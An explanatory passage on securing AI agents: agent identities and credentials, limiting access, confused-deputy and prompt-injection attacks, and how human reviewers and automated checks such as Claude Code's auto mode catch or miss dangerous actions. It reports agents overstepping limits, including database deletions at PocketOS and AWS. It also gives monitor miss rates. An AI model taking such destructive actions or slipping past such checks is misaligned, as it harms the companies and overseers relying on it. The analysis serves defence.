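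Anthropic measured how long agents work and how often people step in, while the security companies' surveys covered what agents can access. An agent with too much access can do harm quickly. According to ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, a Claude-powered programming agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in nine seconds. A typical Claude Code turn lasts five times as long.

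They also have different tasks in mind. Software development made up almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. Programmers can test code before release and restore an earlier version, so they often gain little by approving each edit. They can't do the same with a payment or a change to a live database. If a programmer approves every edit in a test project but lets the agent hold the password to the live database, the agent has too little autonomy over the edits and too much access to the database.

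## Giving agents their own identity and limited access

The programmer in that example could keep the agent away from the live database by giving it an account that can access only the test project. To use an account, an agent presents a credential, such as a password, a digital key or an OAuth token like the one stolen in the Vercel case. Anyone who copies the credential can usually do whatever the account allows. A company therefore has to control what each account can access and how long its credentials work.

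### One agent from registration to retirement

Suppose the online shop is about to put its refund agent to work. It first records the agent's purpose, accounts, tools, access end date and named owner in an inventory. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, whom Zorz quotes, thinks the owner should be the business leader who approved the use, here the head of customer service. The security chief would answer for what the agent can access and how quickly somebody can stop it. If a strange payment appears, the shop can use the inventory to see which agents can make payments, and the owner can say whether the payment was part of the agent's job.

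An inventory that relies on staff to fill in a form will have gaps, as one firm discovered when the Australian regulator ASIC asked about its models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend a registry that controls access, so that systems reject any agent or key not listed in it. But the registry cannot stop an agent that uses an employee's own login, because the agent's activity appears under the employee's name.

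The agent next needs its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. If the shop gave the refund agent and a stock-ordering agent the same key, it could not cancel one agent's access without stopping the other. Anyone who stole that key could both pay refunds and order stock.

The refund agent should use temporary credentials instead of a permanent key to the payment system. When it has a refund to pay, it can prove its identity to an internal service, which issues a credential that expires when the job is done. Someone who later finds that credential in a log file can't use it, whereas a stolen permanent key would keep working until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled it.

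The shop also lists what the agent may use. The agent may read orders and the refund policy, write to the customer concerned and pay refunds of up to $100. Without this list, the agent can do whatever its account happened to allow at setup. The list should name approved tools and their versions, because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones. The agencies also warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

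Software should then check each request against the list, rather than checking only when the agent starts. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component, and the permission the agent received at start-up lets the attacker use sensitive account functions. The attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them from the customer-support agent. Checking each request also means that if the shop lowers the refund limit to $50, the new limit applies to the next refund without a restart.

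When the shop replaces the agent, it has to cancel the agent's identity, any tokens other companies' systems issued to the agent, and any scheduled scripts the agent left behind. If the shop only switches off the agent, those tokens still work, and nobody is likely to be watching an account they believe is out of use. The shop should keep the agent's inventory entry and mark it as retired, so that an investigator who finds the agent in an old log can still trace its owner.

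### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, thieves used the tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from many companies. These companies had put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Drift's AI had no known part in the theft, and the tokens would have given the thieves the same access if Drift had been an ordinary contact form.

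The case is relevant mainly to how long credentials last. Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott. If they had the tokens by the end of June, their access still worked more than five weeks later. Shorter-lived tokens might not have been enough, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News. Software uses these to get a new access token when the old one expires.

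Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The intruder entered its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and returned about four and a half days later, on 17 August, to copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare has since replaced the credentials of connected services every week. If it had already been doing so, on a day unrelated to the attack, there would have been about a 64% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of a replacement between the break-in and the copying. The replacement would have stopped the copying only if the intruder could not steal the new credential as well.

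The stolen data also put other companies at risk, because Cloudflare's customers had pasted secrets into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text, replaced them all, and found no sign of misuse. Narrower access limited the damage from the stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. These opened only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically linked to Drift, and the thieves read email from very few of them.

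Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes failed attempts to use a stolen but valid Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. The account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and the thieves were connecting from elsewhere. Okta also recommends tying each token to the software that requested it, so that a copy does not work on another machine. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in telling this story, but the address restriction that blocked the token is simple and does not depend on its products. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls with protecting the company when attackers compromised another supplier that November.

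### Whose account the agent uses

If the shop finds a $90 refund that nobody remembers approving, the account the agent used determines what the shop can learn from the payment log.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the log records | Effect of cutting off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It borrows a clerk's account | Everything the clerk can reach | The clerk paid $90 | The clerk loses access too |
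| It shares a service account with other agents | Everything that any of them needs | The support account paid $90 | All of those agents stop |
| It has its own identity and acts for the clerk | Only what both the agent and the clerk may use | The refund agent paid $90 for the clerk | Only this agent stops |

If the agent borrows the clerk's account, the shop cannot tell which of them made the payment. A shared service account shows that software made it, but not which agent or for whom. Only the third arrangement leaves a usable record of who did what, because the agent must present both its own identity and proof that the clerk delegated the task to it.

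Joshi and colleagues cite an extension of two widely used login standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, that adds credentials for delegating work to agents. They also argue that a company's rules should name the issuers whose signatures it accepts. Otherwise an agent could obtain an exception by presenting a credential that describes its holder as a compliance officer but comes from an unknown issuer.

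In autonomous mode, a customer's email may start the agent with no clerk involved. The log should then record the agent, the customer and the message. The shop can also limit the agent's access for that task to that customer's orders, so that the email cannot expose another customer's orders.

A borrowed account may be good enough for an assistant that only reads files and drafts text, but it is much riskier for an agent that can change a live system, as a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) suggests.

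Four people familiar with a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", GeekWire reports. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro normally needed two people to approve changes. But it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which summarises a report in The Verge.

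Amazon disputes that AI caused the disruption, attributing it instead to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

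The two accounts of the December disruption are largely compatible. The misconfigured role would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources describe why it did so. Amazon is right that the access error would have been dangerous with any tool, but an engineer with the same excess access might never have used it that way. Amazon sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous, so an outsider can't settle how much the tool was to blame. Either way, the case supports giving an agent its own identity, with narrower permissions than its operator has. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

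### The confused deputy

A separate identity is not enough if other people can use the agent's authority. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker breaks into a minor tool and sends carefully written requests through it to the procurement agent, without needing the agent's credentials. Suppose the tool can look up delivery dates but cannot approve payments. The agent can approve them, so when it acts on a request from the tool, the payment system receives an approval from a trusted agent. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output, so they accept the result too.

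Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that is led to use its access on behalf of someone who doesn't have that access. The payment system checked whether the procurement agent was allowed to approve payments, but not whether the request came from someone who was allowed to approve them.

Passing on the requester's identity helps when software can trace where a request began. If the delivery tool sends a payment request directly, the system can refuse it because the tool has no authority over payments. Tracing is harder when the tool returns text that the language model processes along with its other input. The model may then generate a payment request while working for a legitimate buyer. Software can identify the buyer who started the task, but it cannot reliably determine which sentence in the model's input led to the request. A prompt injection in an email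 causes the same problem.

Delegation still limits an attacker to actions that both the buyer and the agent are allowed to take. If the buyer can approve payments of up to $20,000, the attacker cannot get $90,000 approved in one request. To reduce the risk further, the company has to limit the agent itself, for example by letting it approve only invoices that match an existing order and a recorded delivery. An attacker would then have to falsify those records as well.

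### What an attacker can reach through one agent

An agent's blast radius is everything that could be damaged if the agent fails or someone takes it over. This includes what the agent could damage with its own permissions and what other agents could damage with theirs by acting on its output. The agencies warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can also affect the one that trusts it.

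Suppose the shop divides its refund work among three agents:

- The mail agent reads customers' messages and writes refund tickets. It cannot make payments.
- The refund agent pays any ticket of up to $100 into the bank account named on it. It draws on a refund account that holds $30,000.
- The accounts agent moves up to $50,000 a day from the shop's main account into the refund account whenever the refund agent reports a low balance. It cannot pay anyone outside the shop.

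An attacker who takes over the mail agent can write false tickets. The refund agent pays them until its account runs low, and the accounts agent then refills it. The shop could lose $80,000 in a day this way, even though the mail agent has no access to money. Taking over the refund agent puts the same amount at risk. Taking over only the accounts agent would not let the attacker take any money out, although that agent can move more in a day than the refund account holds.

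The mail agent is the easiest of the three to attack with a prompt injection because it reads text from strangers all day. If the shop reviewed only direct permissions, it would probably give this agent the least attention.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. Separation does little good if each agent acts on whatever the previous one sends without checking it. If the refund agent looked up each order itself and refunded it only once, to the card the customer had used, an attacker could no longer use a forged ticket to send money to their own account. If a person also had to approve every refill, the most the shop could lose in a day would fall from $80,000 to $30,000.

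The $80,000 is an upper limit on the financial loss. The actual loss could be lower, because an attacker might trip an alarm after 50 false refunds or the refund agent might reject some tickets. The figure excludes other harm, such as the exposure of customers' messages. But the shop can estimate a limit like this before launch, without predicting how an attack will happen.

### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

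A much larger theft, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, also passed through several systems. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, put the impact at about $6.3 billion. The company's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, from which an attacker had reached an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals.

In early November, Binance gave a fuller account of the theft, which added that an internal AI tool was involved. The attackers used a fake recruitment process and a tampered developer download, and Binance's own AI tools helped them reach its wallet engineers' devices, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the company's report does not establish that an autonomous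 AI planned or carried out the theft. The findings are preliminary and still subject to investigation and independent review.

An internal AI tool that many employees use can pose more risk than it appears to if an attacker can use it to reach the people who run the systems that move money. Binance could have reduced that risk by keeping the tool off wallet engineers' devices or limiting what it could do there. The public accounts do not give enough detail to tell which permission mattered most.

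The last step also resembles the confused deputy. Binance found no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked, which suggests that the attackers reached a service that could already authorise transactions instead of stealing a key. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers after the theft.

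### Instructions and enforced limits

If the shop only told its agent, "Never refund more than $100," the model would process this instruction along with the customer's message and the refund policy, and it would usually comply. If 40 customers a day asked for more than $100 and the model followed the instruction 99.5% of the time, it would break the limit about once every five days (40 × 0.005 = 0.2 a day). An attacker could also keep rewording a request until one version worked.

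A limit in the payment system, like the treasury rule for supplier payments, would reject a $101 refund no matter how the model came to request it. Joshi and colleagues contrast this approach with A2AS, a security framework that relies mainly on the model's own reasoning to apply a company's policies. Its designers acknowledge that variations in this reasoning can lead the model to misread a policy or comply only partly, a weakness they call "security reasoning drift".

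Many companies still favour controls built into the AI. Zorz describes security decision-makers who ranked built-in guardrails near the top and an explicit list of permissions last, although most of them agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than predicting every threat.

Enforced limits can fail too. The shop might set the wrong amount, or leave the agent a second route to the payment system that bypasses the check. According to Amazon, the Kiro disruption involved an access control that somebody had configured wrongly. An agent that can edit its own permissions has no real limit, and the agencies advise companies to prohibit such edits.

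Instructions remain useful for decisions that are hard to turn into a fixed rule. Software can check that a refund is below $100, but not whether a customer's photograph shows a faulty kettle or one the customer dropped. The shop can instruct the model to make that judgement and have software enforce the refund limit, so a bad judgement costs less than $100.

### What tight limits cost

An agent with narrow access will sometimes fail at legitimate work. In the Meridian task, the serious support case was recorded under the customer's parent account. An administrator who gave the agent access only to Meridian's own records would have followed least privilege as most people understand it, but the agent would have missed the case and never emailed the support-escalation team. People might not notice the omission, because an agent that cannot find a record may report that there isn't one.

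Somebody also has to keep the limits up to date. If a company has 200 agents and each needs one access change a month that takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 100 hours a month, well over half of one person's working time. If reviewers fall behind, staff will ask for broad permissions so they don't have to ask again.

Better access rules can save some of this work. With ordinary rules, a hospital that wants to keep agents away from protected health information has to list every type of protected record and update the list whenever a new type appears. The prototype that Joshi and colleagues built stores the relationships between types, so once someone has classified a paediatric oncology record as a health record, the general prohibition covers it automatically. The hospital still has to maintain the classification, and a mistake there would affect every rule that uses it.

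Strict checks can also stop work when the checking service breaks down. Denying requests when this happens, as that prototype does, is the safe choice for a payment. But if every agent depends on the same service, an outage would stop all of them, including those that only look up delivery dates. A company may decide to let a few harmless actions continue during an outage.

Some limits work only if the software provider supports them. Okta's restriction on network addresses worked because Salesforce supports it, but many providers do not. Okta also had to route its employees' traffic through a private network to make their addresses predictable. CyberScoop reports that many companies go without such restrictions because setting them up is often laborious and needs help from every vendor involved.

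Companies are reluctant to narrow an agent's access once it works, so permissions granted for a trial can stay open. The shop could avoid this problem by starting with narrow access and recording every request the system denies. After two weeks, the agent's owner could grant the permissions that legitimate refunds needed and leave the rest closed. This works best on test data or with a clerk handling the blocked cases, because otherwise customers' refunds would be delayed.

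Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that some employee permissions had become looser during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). The company now plans to limit staff to the information their jobs require and to bring in three outside security firms for audits. It is unclear whether the looser permissions helped the thieves, but Binance is working out who needs what access after the theft, when it could have done so as it introduced the AI tools.

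## Approving actions: people, automated checks and their error rates

An agent with narrow access can still misuse the access it has. The shop's $100 limit, for example, doesn't stop its agent from refunding the wrong customer. A company can therefore require approval for individual actions, either from a person, as in supervised mode, or from an automated check by a second AI model.

People and automated checks can both make two kinds of mistake when they review an action. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions they approve, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions they block. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because a clerk who approves every refund has a false-positive rate of zero but stops no bad refunds.

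### Why approval weakens with volume

People pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions, a decline known as approval fatigue. Hospitals met a similar problem earlier with software that warns doctors when they prescribe a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy. Doctors override more than 90% of these alerts, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Many of the overrides are probably correct, because the alerts are not specific enough, but doctors who are used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss a valid one out of habit.

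In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue in doctors, having too much to read and seeing the same alert too often. A programmer who supervises an agent can get dozens of mostly similar requests in an afternoon, and so have both problems.

Dangerous requests are also rare, which makes them easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of cases, and 30% when targets appeared in 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Reading a command is a different task from searching an image, so these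 rates may not apply to people who approve commands.

Some people stop using the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

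Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a company less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five. This result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from a study of people, and it depends on how quickly the reviewer tires.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click through without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts are for harmless actions, which a perfect reviewer would also approve. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved an even higher share, 713 of 720 requests (99%), in an internal example from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous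 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A test of whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests has to include some that are known to be dangerous.

The difference between the two figures is more informative because it shows that users do object to some things. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, unrelated to danger.

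The reasons programmers give for interrupting agents fit this explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

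Human judgment therefore seems most useful for setting the agent's goals and limits. Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent to refund everyone who bought a faulty kettle, and its plan includes buyers of a different model. The manager can spot this in one sentence of the plan, but would probably miss it when approving 200 refunds one by one. The agent may not follow an approved plan, though, so something still has to check its individual actions.

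### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's "auto mode" gives most of that checking to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sequence:

1. Some actions are always allowed. The agent may read and search files, and it may do anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code. Auto mode suspends broader rules that would allow almost any command.
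2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder without a check, since programmers can usually undo such edits.
3. Everything else goes to a fast check, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. An AI model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast check objects, a slower check looks at the same request. The model now reasons through the case before deciding, which costs more but corrects many false alarms.
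5. If the slower check also objects, the software blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking a person. If the agent is running with nobody present, the software stops it.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looks up the running jobs, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the user never named that job, which could belong to a colleague. The agent can then ask which job the user meant.

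The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. It therefore has to judge an action such as a deletion by what the user asked for rather than by the agent's reasons. A separate program scans incoming material for prompt injections and warns the agent if it finds one.

Auto mode counts as autonomous operation until the agent hits the limit on blocked actions and a person takes over the approvals. Anthropic has since specified some actions that the check should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

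### The March 2026 tests

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the two checks on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions let through, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions let through, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

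The slower check removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast check correctly flagged. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The fast check alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions and miss about seven dangerous ones. The two checks together would block about 400 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. Avoiding some 8,100 needless blocks is worth letting through ten more dangerous actions if the worst the agent can do is spoil a test project, but not if it can delete the customer database.

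The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from nine misses in only 52 actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The check might do better or worse on those actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The second group may be small, and Anthropic tested this in its next experiment.

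### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it.

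The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
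| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both a person and the automated check, and stopped any command that either one rejected, it would have stopped 943 commands. The check alone would have stopped 937 and the person alone 143, so adding the person to the check raises the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also helped least with the commands that auto mode missed, where the company would need them most. They refused only 5% of those commands (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked (137 of 937). If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six refusals.

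Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

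### How far to trust the result

Anthropic tested its own product, chose the dangerous commands and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. In the same announcement, it promoted auto mode by saying that business teams using it complete about 25% more code submissions. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but an outside team might have chosen commands that were harder for the software or easier for people.

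The testers' own code was also not at risk, and a programmer who could lose a week of work might read more carefully. Earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, partly supports this objection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of people working with AI advice. Five of the nine that found automation bias had used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

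Expertise does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the experiment doesn't show how many cancers radiologists miss in practice.

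People also corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Refusing a permission prompt often takes more work than approving it, because a user who refuses must find another way to finish the task.

Programmers working on their own projects also say they approve actions without looking closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often did so for at least one type of action, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of those who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both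 hear about more incidents and see more prompts.

Anthropic tried to answer the objection about stakes by having a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or have worked on safer projects.

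The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in about 0.06% of all manual sessions (0.01 × 6.3%) and 0.07% of all auto-mode sessions (0.03 × 2.4%), so auto mode would have had the higher rate. This comparison therefore adds little to the experiment, in which people and software judged the same commands.

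### Other tests of people and software

No independent team appears to have repeated the 1,053-person experiment. Two smaller studies asked a similar question, and people did much better in both.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary short prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry spent a simulated day with an AI assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time.

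Both studies made the task easier than it is at work, because unsafe requests were common, sessions were short, and participants had only to judge requests. Yan also described each action in plain language. But some of Yan's cases were mild, such as $12 of travel insurance that a participant could reasonably have wanted. Anthropic's setting was closer to daily use in one important respect, since the dangerous command appeared once, unexpectedly, among routine prompts. The 13.6% is best read as the result for distracted people with poor information, not as a limit on what human reviewers can do.

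The software's score also depends on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier version of auto mode deliberately ambiguous tasks, a different workload from Anthropic's. It missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that the reviewer in Codex caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, close to Anthropic's 89%. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

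Outside firms have tested auto mode too, though Anthropic arranged the work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for almost all of that result.

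The tests give good reason to prefer an automated check to a tired person clicking through routine prompts, but they don't show that either is reliable when an action is rare, ambiguous and expensive.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should prevent agents from taking high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without prior human approval. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice seems odd given an experiment in which people stopped only six commands that the software had missed.

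Testers in Anthropic's experiment saw a long series of prompts of every kind, whereas the agencies advise having a person review a few serious ones. The agencies recommend sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept agreement among several agents in place of a person's approval.

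The shop could sort its agent's actions like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Adding a note to an order: allow it and keep a record | A $90 refund: automated check and a spending limit |
| Serious harm | Changing every price on the website: automated check and a person | Deleting customer records: automated check and a person, or a ban |

The shop has to consider harm and reversibility together. It may never get a mistaken $90 refund back, but the loss is too small to justify having a person check every refund. It can correct a wrong price in minutes, but by then a thousand customers may have ordered kettles for $9. The likelihood of a mistake also matters. If the agent often confuses two products, the shop might require approval for refunds on those two until somebody fixes the problem.

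Some products already sort actions in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. The user must confirm actions with real-world consequences, must watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and cannot use it for some high-risk tasks. Programmers say they make similar distinctions. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, although a third had become less careful about requests over time.

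Sorting actions leaves time for careful review. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds with the best version of the prompt. If the shop's agent takes 500 actions a day, reviewing all of them at that speed would take over four and a half hours. If only five need a person, the reviews would take less than three minutes, so the clerk could spend much longer on each.

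People spend the extra seconds reading better information. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent attaches the raw invoice rows. An ordinary prompt shows an approved recipient and a harmless file name. The best prompt in the study repeated the user's restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated that the file came from raw invoice rows, with links to the evidence. People approved 24% of unsafe requests with this prompt, compared with 55% with the ordinary one. With the best prompt, they also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8%.

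Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24% with the specially designed screen could be chance. A company could therefore gain much of the benefit just by showing the reviewer the original instruction and the agent's earlier steps.

If people working under better conditions had caught 76% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the combined total would have been about 1,025 instead of 943. That estimate is optimistic, because those commands were probably harder than average, but it shows why adding a person can be worthwhile for a serious action and nearly worthless for a stream of routine ones. None of these experiments tested the case the agencies have in mind, in which a responsible employee has enough time to review a few high-stakes changes. The agencies' advice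 is sensible, but it is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough to prevent overreach. Yan let one group of participants set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than the people who had to approve everything. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Still, it suggests that a company should ban what it never wants an agent to do instead of leaving the decision to a prompt.

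A reviewer may also check a request less carefully after learning that software has approved it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people become worse at catching an automated system's failures as the system becomes more accurate. The shop could show the clerk the order and the policy without the automated verdict, so that the clerk has to form a view first. It could also occasionally add a harmless test request that the clerk should refuse. These tests would measure the clerk's false-negative rate, which can't be determined from the approval rate.

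In a separate technical test, Yan used an AI model to sort software tools by their consequences, and it made errors. When a rule banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. A company with a few dozen tools can have a person check the list, and should check it again whenever a tool changes. An action can also become harder to undo even when the tools stay the same. For example, a shop can easily undo the deletion of a customer's record while it has a working backup, but if the backup fails, the deletion belongs in a different box of the table.

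## Watching, stopping and undoing what agents do

Some harmful agent actions will get through any approval process a company uses. Someone then has to find out what the agent did, stop it and repair the damage. Much of that work depends on records the company was already keeping when the mistake happened.

### What to record

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $900 to the customer with the broken kettle, because it picked the order for the espresso machine. The amount was over the agent's $100 limit, so a clerk had to approve it, and did. To reconstruct the payment, the shop needs six records:

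| Record | What it contains here | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's email about a $90 kettle | The customer did not ask for $900 |
| Identity | The refund agent's own account | No employee or other agent sent the payment |
| Material read | Both orders, and the refund policy in force that day | The right order was among the material |
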